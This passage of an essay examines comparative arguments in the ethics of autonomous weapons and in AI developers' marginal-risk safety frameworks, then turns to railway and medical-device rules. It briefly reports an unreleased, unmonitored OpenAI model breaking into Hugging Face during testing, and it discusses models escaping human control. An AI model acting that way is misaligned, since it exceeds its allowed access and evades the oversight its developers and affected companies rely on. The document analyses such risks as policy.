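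He then turns to enemy soldiers. On his reading of Nagel, attackers must maintain a relationship with the people they attack, one that acknowledges those people's humanity. That relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon selects a target, because no person decides whether this particular soldier should live or die.

### Asaro and Heyns on dignity

*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes two similar arguments. In one, made in 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing is justified only if it isn't arbitrary, which requires a considered and informed decision by someone who understands the value of a life. Machines don't understand this, so Asaro concludes that they may not make the decision, even when the target is legitimate.

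Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, held that everyone has a right to be treated as an individual person and not as an object, especially in decisions that could end their life. A machine follows rules that were set in advance or that it derived from past data. Its victim can't appeal to another person's humanity, and so loses any hope of mercy.

Asaro's argument is about the killer's duty and Heyns's is about the victim's right, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same killing. If an officer studies a target for an hour and then fires a missile from another continent, the officer has made the considered decision that Asaro requires, but the victim still has nobody to plead with.

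### Whether a shell shows more respect

The usual reply to all three arguments is that killing with accepted weapons is no more respectful of the victims than killing by machine. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a mortar crew firing at enemy positions. The shells kill whoever happens to be nearby, and nobody may ever know why one soldier died and not another. A machine's choice of one enemy soldier out of three is no more arbitrary. A machine can't appreciate the value of life, but Leveringhaus doubts that NATO's pilots gave much thought to it either when they bombed map coordinates from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war.

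Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the machine doesn't decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people wrote, and so a person has already decided to kill. Heller accepts that this person chooses a class of targets and not an individual, but says that armed forces have long done the same. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Against Heyns, Heller argues that people killed by a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet are just as faceless as those killed by an autonomous weapon, and that they can't tell whether a human being or a machine released the bomb.

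Sparrow anticipated this difficulty. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a site 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there. With a mine or an improvised bomb, nobody knows who the victim will be until somebody sets it off. If a relationship of respect is possible with these weapons, Sparrow sees no reason why it couldn't exist between a commander and the people an autonomous weapon kills. He concludes that the strongest version of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the relevant relationship is between its victims and the officer who launched it.

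He also points out that the more defenders of these weapons praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the machine simply transmits its user's intentions. Wood avoids this problem by insisting that his drone makes no choices, but manufacturers who advertise their systems' judgement can't easily make that claim.

The reply works well against the claim that killing is wrong when the attacker is far away or doesn't know the victim, but less well against Heyns when the machine replaces someone who could have shown mercy. People under a falling bomb have nobody to plead with, so replacing the bomb with a drone doesn't take away any chance of mercy. Soldiers cornered by an infantry team might persuade someone to spare them, and would lose that chance if the army sent a drone instead. Whether a machine takes away a hope of mercy therefore depends on what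 it replaces, even though Heyns's argument was supposed to hold whatever the alternative.

### Respect as a convention

Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is still a war crime because it expresses contempt for the soldier's humanity. Societies differ much more over what counts as mutilation than over the duty to respect the dead. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin", and he cites a survey that found high public hostility to the idea. On this view, firing a missile from an autonomous aircraft can be disrespectful even if firing the same missile from a helicopter is not.

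Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, two American philosophers, replied in the same journal later in 2016. They argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it can't support a moral distinction. They add that if it would be permissible for an army to send soldiers, but autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. This is persuasive about civilians. A family would hardly feel respected if the army chose the more dangerous option out of respect for them. But Sparrow is also concerned about enemy soldiers, and an army could protect civilians while still treating those soldiers as vermin.

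Because Sparrow's objection appeals to convention, he accepts that it could lapse. If the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to killer robots, as they got used to artillery and submarines. Anscombe's prohibition can't lapse in this way. She contrasts it with the Queensberry rules of boxing, which bind only those who have agreed to them. Sparrow's prohibition falls between the two, because he grounds it in a lasting duty of respect but holds that public opinion determines whether killing by robot violates that duty.

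### Likeness to mines and missiles

If autonomous and older weapons are morally alike, as a parity argument claims, then either both are acceptable or neither is. Leveringhaus says either all these forms of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does. Sparrow similarly observes that the comparison might make people more uneasy about familiar weapons.

The sensible course is to start from whichever judgement is more secure. Most people who aren't pacifists believe that an army may fire a cruise missile at an enemy barracks, so an autonomous weapon's close resemblance to that missile would count in its favour. A close resemblance to anti-personnel mines would count against it, because most states have banned them. Heller writes that the objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to weapons that states have used for decades "without significant ethical objection".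 That may be true of his torpedo, but it isn't true of mines, or of the signature strikes he also mentions. In those strikes, American drones attacked groups of men who fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, although nobody knew who they were.

The new weapon also has to resemble the older one in whatever made the older one objectionable. Mines go on maiming civilians for years, which a short-lived drone doesn't do, but other autonomous weapons might. Leveringhaus worries that an autonomous submarine on an undisclosed patrol might stay armed after the war because nobody could reach it to switch it off.

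His choice between pacifism and accepting all these forms of killing is too stark. Someone can accept a missile strike on a barracks, where an officer has good reason to think the people inside are soldiers, and still reject a machine that searches a district for people who look like soldiers. The officer doesn't know the names of the people in either group, but has a much better reason for attacking the first.

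### Heller on the idealised soldier

Heller also accuses the critics of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly, controls fear and anger, and thinks about the gravity of each killing. Heller cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, stress and exhaustion distort decisions, especially in danger. In a firefight, most soldiers mainly want to survive. Distance doesn't guarantee reflection either, since one drone pilot described remote combat as "like a video game".

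This is a serious problem for the claim that human soldiers usually do what Asaro requires, but less of one for the claim that they ought to. People often break promises, but that doesn't show they have no duty to keep them. An army can discipline or retrain a pilot who treats killing as a game, but a machine has no attitude toward killing that it could come to see as wrong.

Heller may be idealising the machine in turn. He says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than human soldiers ever have. To show that machines can recognise uniforms, he cites a Chinese company whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Accuracy on those photographs is a poor guide to how well software will recognise muddy soldiers behind smoke, or soldiers who are trying to fool it.

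Even so, some critics accept that the results matter. Heller quotes a 2013 UN report in which Heyns wrote that there might be an obligation to use machines if they could comply with humanitarian law better than humans.

### When enough lives are at stake

Deontologists believe that duties and rights limit what people may do to bring about good results. Threshold deontologists add that a prohibition no longer applies when obeying it would lead to enough harm. If obeying it would lead to N more deaths than breaking it, the prohibition holds as long as N is below some threshold T. T has to be well above one, or the view would amount to little more than counting lives.

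The best-known military example is the "supreme emergency" in the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer allows leaders to override the ban on attacking civilians only if the danger is imminent and the threatened disaster is of the worst kind, such as conquest by Nazi Germany. He thought the British bombing of German cities might have met this test while Britain stood alone and had no other effective weapon. He thought the later raids, which killed most of the victims, and the bombing of Hiroshima failed it.

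Nagel comes close to this view. He thinks people should keep to absolutist restrictions unless the case for breaking them is overwhelmingly weighty and extremely certain. He suspects that beyond that point a person may have no innocent option left, because the conflict between the two ways of thinking cannot always be resolved.

A common objection to threshold deontology is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing an innocent person is forbidden when it would save 999 people and allowed when it would save 1,000. Threshold deontologists can reply that many useful boundaries are vague. Anscombe makes a similar point about the line between legitimate and illegitimate targets. But she would not accept a threshold for murder, and she mocks people who ask whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand isn't enough.

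The savings in lives that defenders of autonomous weapons describe are usually far below Walzer's threshold. In Wood's example, the drone saves two to five civilians compared with the bomb. Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller quotes, imagine autonomous weapons reducing civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. They think this "might very well" outweigh the machines' inability to act for the right reasons. But even the loss of 9,000 lives would not be a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense, which requires something like the destruction of a people.

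But Walzer was discussing deliberate attacks on civilians. Disrespectfully killing an enemy soldier whom the army was entitled to kill anyway is surely a lesser wrong, so the threshold for justifying it should be lower. If using the drone were wrong only because it broke a convention about respect, saving a single life might be enough. Most people would forgive someone for mistreating a corpse if that were the only way to save a life.

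Leveringhaus suggests a higher bar. His own argument is that soldiers can refuse to fire, and often have, even when killing would have been permissible. A machine won't refuse once it has selected its target, so armies lose something valuable when they replace a soldier with one. He says they may trade this loss against lives saved, but only if the gain is large. He doesn't think deontologists could accept such a trade if the machine violated its victims' dignity.

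Adding up the lives saved over many strikes does not help a defender reach a high threshold if every strike also wrongs the people it kills. An army that saves two lives per strike saves 10,000 over 5,000 strikes, but the wrongs add up just as fast, so it is still saving only two lives per strike. The total is also a prediction, correct only if each drone strike replaces a deadlier attack, and Nagel asks for near certainty. Saving a few lives per strike could therefore justify a minor wrong, but not anything close to murder.

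### Why a clear rule might work better

Some people defend an absolute ban without believing that the banned act is always wrong. They argue that people are more reliable at following a rule whose violations anyone can see than at weighing each case correctly. Wartime commanders have strong reasons to overestimate the value of a target and underestimate the harm. Nagel warned that once leaders are allowed to weigh civilian lives against national interests, they can ease their consciences about almost anything by speculating about future peace and freedom.

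Such a ban can save lives even if commanders are usually right about which weapon is less harmful, because their mistakes may kill more people than their correct choices save. Suppose, using invented figures, that commanders judge on 100 occasions that an autonomous drone would be less harmful than their other weapons. They are right 80 times, and each of those strikes saves two civilians, or 160 in all. They are wrong 20 times, and each of those strikes kills ten more civilians than the alternative would have, or 200 in all. A ban would save 40 lives, although it would forbid the better choice four times out of five. But if the commanders were wrong only ten times, the ban would lead to 80 more deaths. With these figures, the ban saves lives only if the commanders are wrong more than one time in six.

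Amoroso and Tamburrini compare the likely results of permitting autonomous weapons with those of banning them. They argue that defenders of the weapons usually count only the harm on the battlefield and assume that everything else stays the same. They warn that the weapons could set off a new arms race and make it easier for governments to start wars, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Swarms of the weapons might also be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, which would weaken deterrence. They conclude that a ban would have better results overall. These consequences are predictions too, and Amoroso and Tamburrini don't estimate how likely each one is. They also accept that measures short of a complete ban might prevent many of them.

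The main drawback of an absolute ban is that it can forbid the less harmful choice. In Wood's example, a commander who obeys a ban on unsupervised drones could lawfully drop a bomb instead and kill more civilians. Heller makes this objection to every argument that would ban autonomous weapons whatever the death toll.

A ban on drones is also difficult to defend under Nagel's test of justifying an act to its victim. It would be hard to tell those civilians that they had to die because the ban saves more people on average. An absolutist can answer that the commander should not attack the building at all, but a ban on drones doesn't require that.

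The line between permitted and banned weapons may also be unclear. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a gun designed to guard the border with North Korea, can fire by itself or wait for a person's approval. Britain's Brimstone missile can follow a laser to a target that a person has picked, or search an area for armoured vehicles on its own. In both cases, changing the mode turns a permitted weapon into a banned one. Inspectors can count the bomblets in a shell, but they can't easily check afterwards which mode a crew used.

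### Putting duties before outcomes

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to combine arguments from duties or rights with arguments from consequences. They hold that when an argument from duties or rights applies to an autonomous weapon, no expected benefit can override it. Otherwise, they judge the weapon by its consequences, including those for international peace. These rules give different results for different systems.

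| System | What it attacks | What the model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence | Incoming rockets | It may fire without human approval, in areas that officers have chosen with the law in mind. |
| Super aEgis II | People | A person should approve each attack. |
| Brimstone in search mode | Armoured vehicles, which may have crews inside | A person must assess the targets, area and timing beforehand, and be able to veto the strike after launch. |
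| Underwater drones that trail missile submarines | Nothing directly | States may have reason to ban them, because exposing the submarines could weaken nuclear deterrence. |

The model explains why someone might accept Iron Dome and reject an unsupervised border gun, although both can select targets and fire by themselves. It also applies to weapons that kill nobody, which arguments about dignity don't cover.

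To justify putting duties first, Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on *jus cogens*, the small group of international rules that states can't set aside even by agreement. They consider it fairly uncontroversial that the basic rules of humanitarian law belong to this group. Even if that is right, killing a soldier with a machine doesn't necessarily break one of those rules. The model covers what to do once a duty applies, but Leveringhaus and Heller deny that this duty applies.

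The model also makes no exception, however many lives the machines would save. If it violates human dignity for unsupervised machines to kill people, an army may not use them even to reduce civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. In practice, the conflict between dignity and saving lives may often be milder, because the model allows armies to use the machine's sensors and software under human control. If a person approved each shot, many of those lives might still be saved.

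A crew firing Brimstone in search mode couldn't exercise the veto that the model requires, because the missile is a fire-and-forget weapon, which Heller defines as one that nobody can recall after launch. To allow a veto, the army would have to stop using that mode or add a radio link, which an enemy could jam.

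## Marginal risk in the evaluation of AI models

Companies that build advanced AI models also defend them by comparison. A model that helps students with chemistry homework might also help a terrorist make a weapon, so the developer has to decide before releasing it how much danger it adds and what protection it needs. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, and stopping thieves from copying the model.

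Several of these frameworks rely on marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at a chosen baseline:

marginal risk = R(with the model) − R(baseline)

R can be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year or the expected number of deaths. Absolute risk is R(with the model), with no baseline subtracted. A developer who releases a model because its marginal risk is close to zero is making the comparative argument, but comparing the model with a search engine or another company's model instead of the artillery shell.

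### Why a difference is easier to estimate

Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that comparing risks can still be informative when their absolute probabilities are uncertain.

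The factor by which an AI model raises a risk can be easier to estimate than the risk itself. In a simple model of biological terrorism, expected deaths in a year are n × p × d, where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the number of deaths from a successful one. Nobody knows any of these well. But if an AI model changes only p, then n and d cancel out, and the risk with the AI model divided by the risk without it is the new p divided by the old one. A developer can estimate that ratio by giving two groups of volunteers a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and letting only one group use the AI model. If 10% of the group with the AI model succeed and 5% of the other group do, the AI model roughly doubles the risk.

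The experiment can show the developer that a probability has doubled, but not what it was originally. An increase from one in a million to two in a million adds far less risk than an increase from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, and calculating the difference in deaths still requires n and d. The ratio also doesn't include any change in n. If a model makes weapons look easier to build, more people may try, just as an army with cheap drones may attack more often.

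### The choice of baseline

Developers and testers use at least five kinds of baseline. Suppose volunteers with a new model complete a test task 10% of the time. The percentages below are invented, but they show how much the estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Difference the new model makes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 1% | 9 points more |
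| The best AI of a past year | 2% | 8 points more |
| The developer's last model | 8% | 2 points more |
| A competitor's model with weaker safeguards | 11% | 1 point fewer |
| Human performance, such as help from a specialist | 15% | 5 points fewer |

The comparison with a specialist is the most favourable to the model and probably the most misleading. Specialists who would help a terrorist are scarce, and each can advise only a few people, while a model can advise thousands at once. A model that gives worse advice than a specialist could therefore still do far more harm.

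Comparing a model with the developer's previous one is a sensible way to find out what has changed. But if the previous model was already dangerous, a new one that is only slightly more dangerous can look safe.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which type they meant. With the figures in the table above, a developer could truthfully report that its model adds nine points or that it adds none, depending on the baseline.

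The label "pre-AI" is loose, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the fixed date matters more. A world with only 2023's models will be the same baseline in 2030, whereas a baseline set by the most dangerous model on the market changes every few months.

### Ten releases at one per cent each

Alaga and Chen warn that if each model is judged against a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk from models already available, every model may seem to add little risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year before the first of ten releases. Each developer accepts an increase of at most one percentage point over the existing risk, and each release adds exactly that much. After the tenth release, the chance is 11% a year.

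| Releases so far | Added by the latest release (post-AI baseline) | Added since before the first (pre-AI baseline) | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 1 point | 2% |
| 2 | 1 point | 2 points | 3% |
| 5 | 1 point | 5 points | 6% |
| 10 | 1 point | 10 points | 11% |

All ten releases pass the post-AI test. With a pre-AI baseline and the same one-point limit, the second release would fail. If the annual chance stayed at 11% after the tenth release, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years would be about 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰). At the original 1% a year, it would be about 10%.

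In principle, someone could find the total by adding up the ten differences. But if five companies made two releases each, each company's own records would show an increase of only two points. And if the tests can't detect changes smaller than two points, the testers could truthfully report that they found no added risk in any of the ten releases.

A developer also has to say whether a "one per cent" increase is relative or absolute. Starting from an annual risk of 1%, ten releases would bring it to 11% if each added one percentage point, but to only about 1.1% if each raised the risk by 1% of its current level. A policy that tolerates a "small" increase without specifying which kind could allow either result.

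A pre-AI baseline also has a weakness. Suppose an eleventh model has the same abilities and safeguards as the tenth, and everyone who might misuse it already has the tenth. Compared with 2023, the eleventh model seems to add ten percentage points of risk, but cancelling it would leave the risk at 11%. The pre-AI baseline shows the total increase in risk, while the post-AI baseline comes closer to showing the effect of one release. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

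### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these references are vague. Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might not include a competitor's model. Microsoft, by contrast, mentioned models that anyone can download.

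Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its position most visibly. Its first framework, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". But by then, under a broader exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

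Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In the policy, Anthropic explains why it dropped its earlier commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

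The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises, for instance, to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, although it has set itself research goals toward that level of security.

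Anthropic still assesses absolute risk. Every three to six months it must publish a report analysing the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it must say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

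One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the development of new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting a rare specialist. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with access "only to the best AI models as of 2023". Because that date is fixed, a competitor can't move Anthropic's model back below the threshold by releasing an equally capable one. Competitors' conduct can still affect what Anthropic does about a model that has crossed it.

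OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar division. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

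- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

These are real restrictions, particularly the public acknowledgement. But when OpenAI's internal advisory group decides whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions don't apply to that decision, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence it without any announcement.

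This text may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability.

Google DeepMind came to rely slightly less on the comparison in 2025. In its February framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept a narrower exception, under which it may lower the recommended level of security against theft if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. This is one of the better uses of a competitor as a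 baseline, because stealing DeepMind's model gains a criminal very little if anyone can download an equally dangerous one.

Meta's framework of February 2025 includes this comparison in its threshold for the "critical" level. A model reaches that level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally capable models, neither model is critical, however dangerous, because each company can say that the scenario would occur without its own. This is the problem of overdetermination in Parfit's example of the two gunmen, and it would arise whenever a competitor caught up. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

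### Three steps to weaker safeguards

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker must show that the competitor's model has passed the danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that matching it would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

The first is hard because developers struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer assessing a competitor's model has to rely on published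 test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own.

Assessing a competitor's safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outside testing may not reveal them all. Two developers can also get equally good protection from different techniques. A developer may therefore overlook a competitor's safeguards and wrongly conclude that its own are no longer worth having. Competition makes both mistakes more tempting, since weaker safeguards save money.

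The uncertainty in the three findings also compounds. If a company is 80% sure of each one, and its errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51% (0.8³).

The answer for the third finding depends on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues argue that when one company lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable model, the risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

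Even the first two conditions can easily fail. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who would misuse a model if they could, only 20 know about an obscure model without safeguards and have the skill to run it, but all 100 already use a popular chatbot that refuses to help. If the chatbot's maker drops its safeguards because the obscure model is just as capable, the number of people who can get help rises from 20 to 100.

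Accidents depend even more directly on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide, and conversations that damage a user's mental health. If a careless competitor has 10 million users and a company with 50 million lowers its safeguards to the same level, about six times as many people face the danger. The competitor's carelessness does not affect the company's 50 million users, unless they would otherwise have switched to the competitor.

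The case for matching a competitor is weakest for models that act on their own. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99%, almost double. Escaped models might also interact, such as by exchanging code. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have been no less harmful if a competitor had failed to monitor its models.

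Given these differences, a single competitor clause covering every danger seems too broad. A competitor clause is easiest to defend for a stolen or misused model when an equally capable one is free, well known and easy to run, and very hard to defend for a model that might cause harm without anyone asking it to.

### The case for comparing

Measuring marginal risk is useful because it helps developers avoid unnecessary safeguards. If a model only repeats what a library book already explains, blocking the answer frustrates students without protecting anyone. Safeguards also take money and computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing its models need by roughly 20%, according to Constantin. A company that used as many resources to block widely available information would have fewer left to address the dangers its models add.

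The other main defence is that a lone developer who stops may not reduce the total risk, and could increase it. Suppose a careful company has 40 million users and its model seriously harms 40 of them, or one in a million. A careless competitor's model harms three in a million. If the careful company withdraws and half its users move to the competitor, 60 of them are harmed instead of 40. If only a quarter move, 30 are harmed. With these figures, withdrawing reduces harm only if fewer than a third of the users move.

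This is a good argument for a careful company to stay in business, but it doesn't show that the company should become less careful. If it kept all its users and lowered its safeguards to the competitor's level, 120 people would come to harm. To justify that, the company would have to show that its safeguards were so expensive or slow that keeping them would drive it out of the market, and that its later contribution would make up for the extra harm.

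Anthropic's argument has this longer-term form, because it rests on the safety research and influence that a responsible developer would lose by falling behind. The argument could be right, but it is much harder to check than a count of users, because it requires a company to predict how valuable its own continued success will be to the world. Almost any company would conclude that its success is valuable.

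Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, first reacted negatively to the 2026 rewrite but came to view it fairly favourably. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and point out that the old promise to pause already had an exception. If Anthropic had kept the promise and the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that admits it may go ahead at high risk and explains why. But they still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to such risks won't cause the same reaction as a pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

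### When every developer points to the others

One objection is that other companies' bad conduct is no excuse. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a similar excuse from defendants who said the enemy had committed the same crimes. A developer can reply that it is claiming only that its own safeguards no longer change the outcome, not that it has a right to retaliate. But the developer is then treating its competitors' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The companies that create those risks could avoid them, even if Anthropic can't, and each of those companies may be making the same calculation about Anthropic.

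Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends "heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it.

The law sometimes holds every contributor to a harm responsible even though none of them made a difference alone. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four mines. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, but they think AI developers could face similar claims. A company that identified a danger and then weakened its safeguards would also find it hard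 to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Competitor clauses can also undermine cooperation. If every company may lower its safeguards to match the least careful one, a single defector can lower the standard for the whole industry. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. They also describe a slower decline, in which several companies each make a small, apparently reasonable reduction and nobody notices the total.

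OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards still depends on how careful the other developer is. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a new competitor at 2. If OpenAI decided that the total risk would not meaningfully increase, it could drop to 3 and still keep its promise.

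Conditional promises can also push standards up. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It makes two stronger promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
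| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |

Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. A promise to delay would disadvantage Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one that worries the company's critics. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

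The two companies' clauses also work differently when a company doesn't know how careful its competitors are. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker before it relaxes its own, so if it can't tell, its safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, or clear evidence that they are far behind, so without such evidence it is free to go ahead. Williams and Freund write that under its old policy Anthropic started from strong safeguards and might lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and might raise them. Since companies usually know little about each other's safeguards, the starting point may matter more than the conditions for changing it.

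A developer doesn't have to use the freedom its policy gives it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a leading company can hold back without waiting for its competitors to agree. Whether it lowers total risk depends on what competitors release in the meantime and how many of Anthropic's customers move to them.

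## Using a baseline together with a fixed limit

Railway engineers chose between comparisons and fixed limits long before AI developers did, and European rail practice includes a rule of each kind. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) briefly defines both. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than an existing one that does a similar job. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) does not allow a new system to add significantly to the risks people already face, however dangerous its predecessor was.

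The number for MEM comes from the European rail standard EN 50126. The standard starts with the risk of being killed by technology, such as transport or machinery, among children aged 5 to 15, the age group where that risk is lowest. It puts this risk at 2 deaths per 10,000 children a year in developed countries. A single new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. The fraction is small because everyone lives with many technical systems at once.

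Suppose a new metro will serve a million people who all face the same risk. MEM limits it to ten deaths a year. If the old metro killed two people a year, GAMAB is stricter, because it limits the new one to two. If the old metro killed 30, GAMAB would allow 30 again, and only MEM would demand an improvement. An authority that applied both rules would hold the new metro to the lower figure:

risk of the new system ≤ the smaller of (risk of the old system, fixed ceiling)

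French law has a principle similar to GAMAB called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), which a decree of May 2003 made binding on urban rail. STRMTG, the state's technical service for cable cars and guided transport, publishes guides to applying it. Its *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), on metros and trams, lets builders offset a weakness in one part of a system with an improvement elsewhere. But fewer accidents to individuals, such as trams hitting pedestrians, can't offset a higher risk of derailments or fires that could kill many people at once. Builders also get no credit for passengers who give up their cars, because counting them would lower the safety of later systems.

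STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) applies the same idea to automated road vehicles. A company may argue by comparison only where no regulation or recognised technical standard applies. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good safety record, and the company must take account of advances in engineering since then.

### Medical devices cleared by likeness

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Manufacturers often don't need to run a clinical trial.

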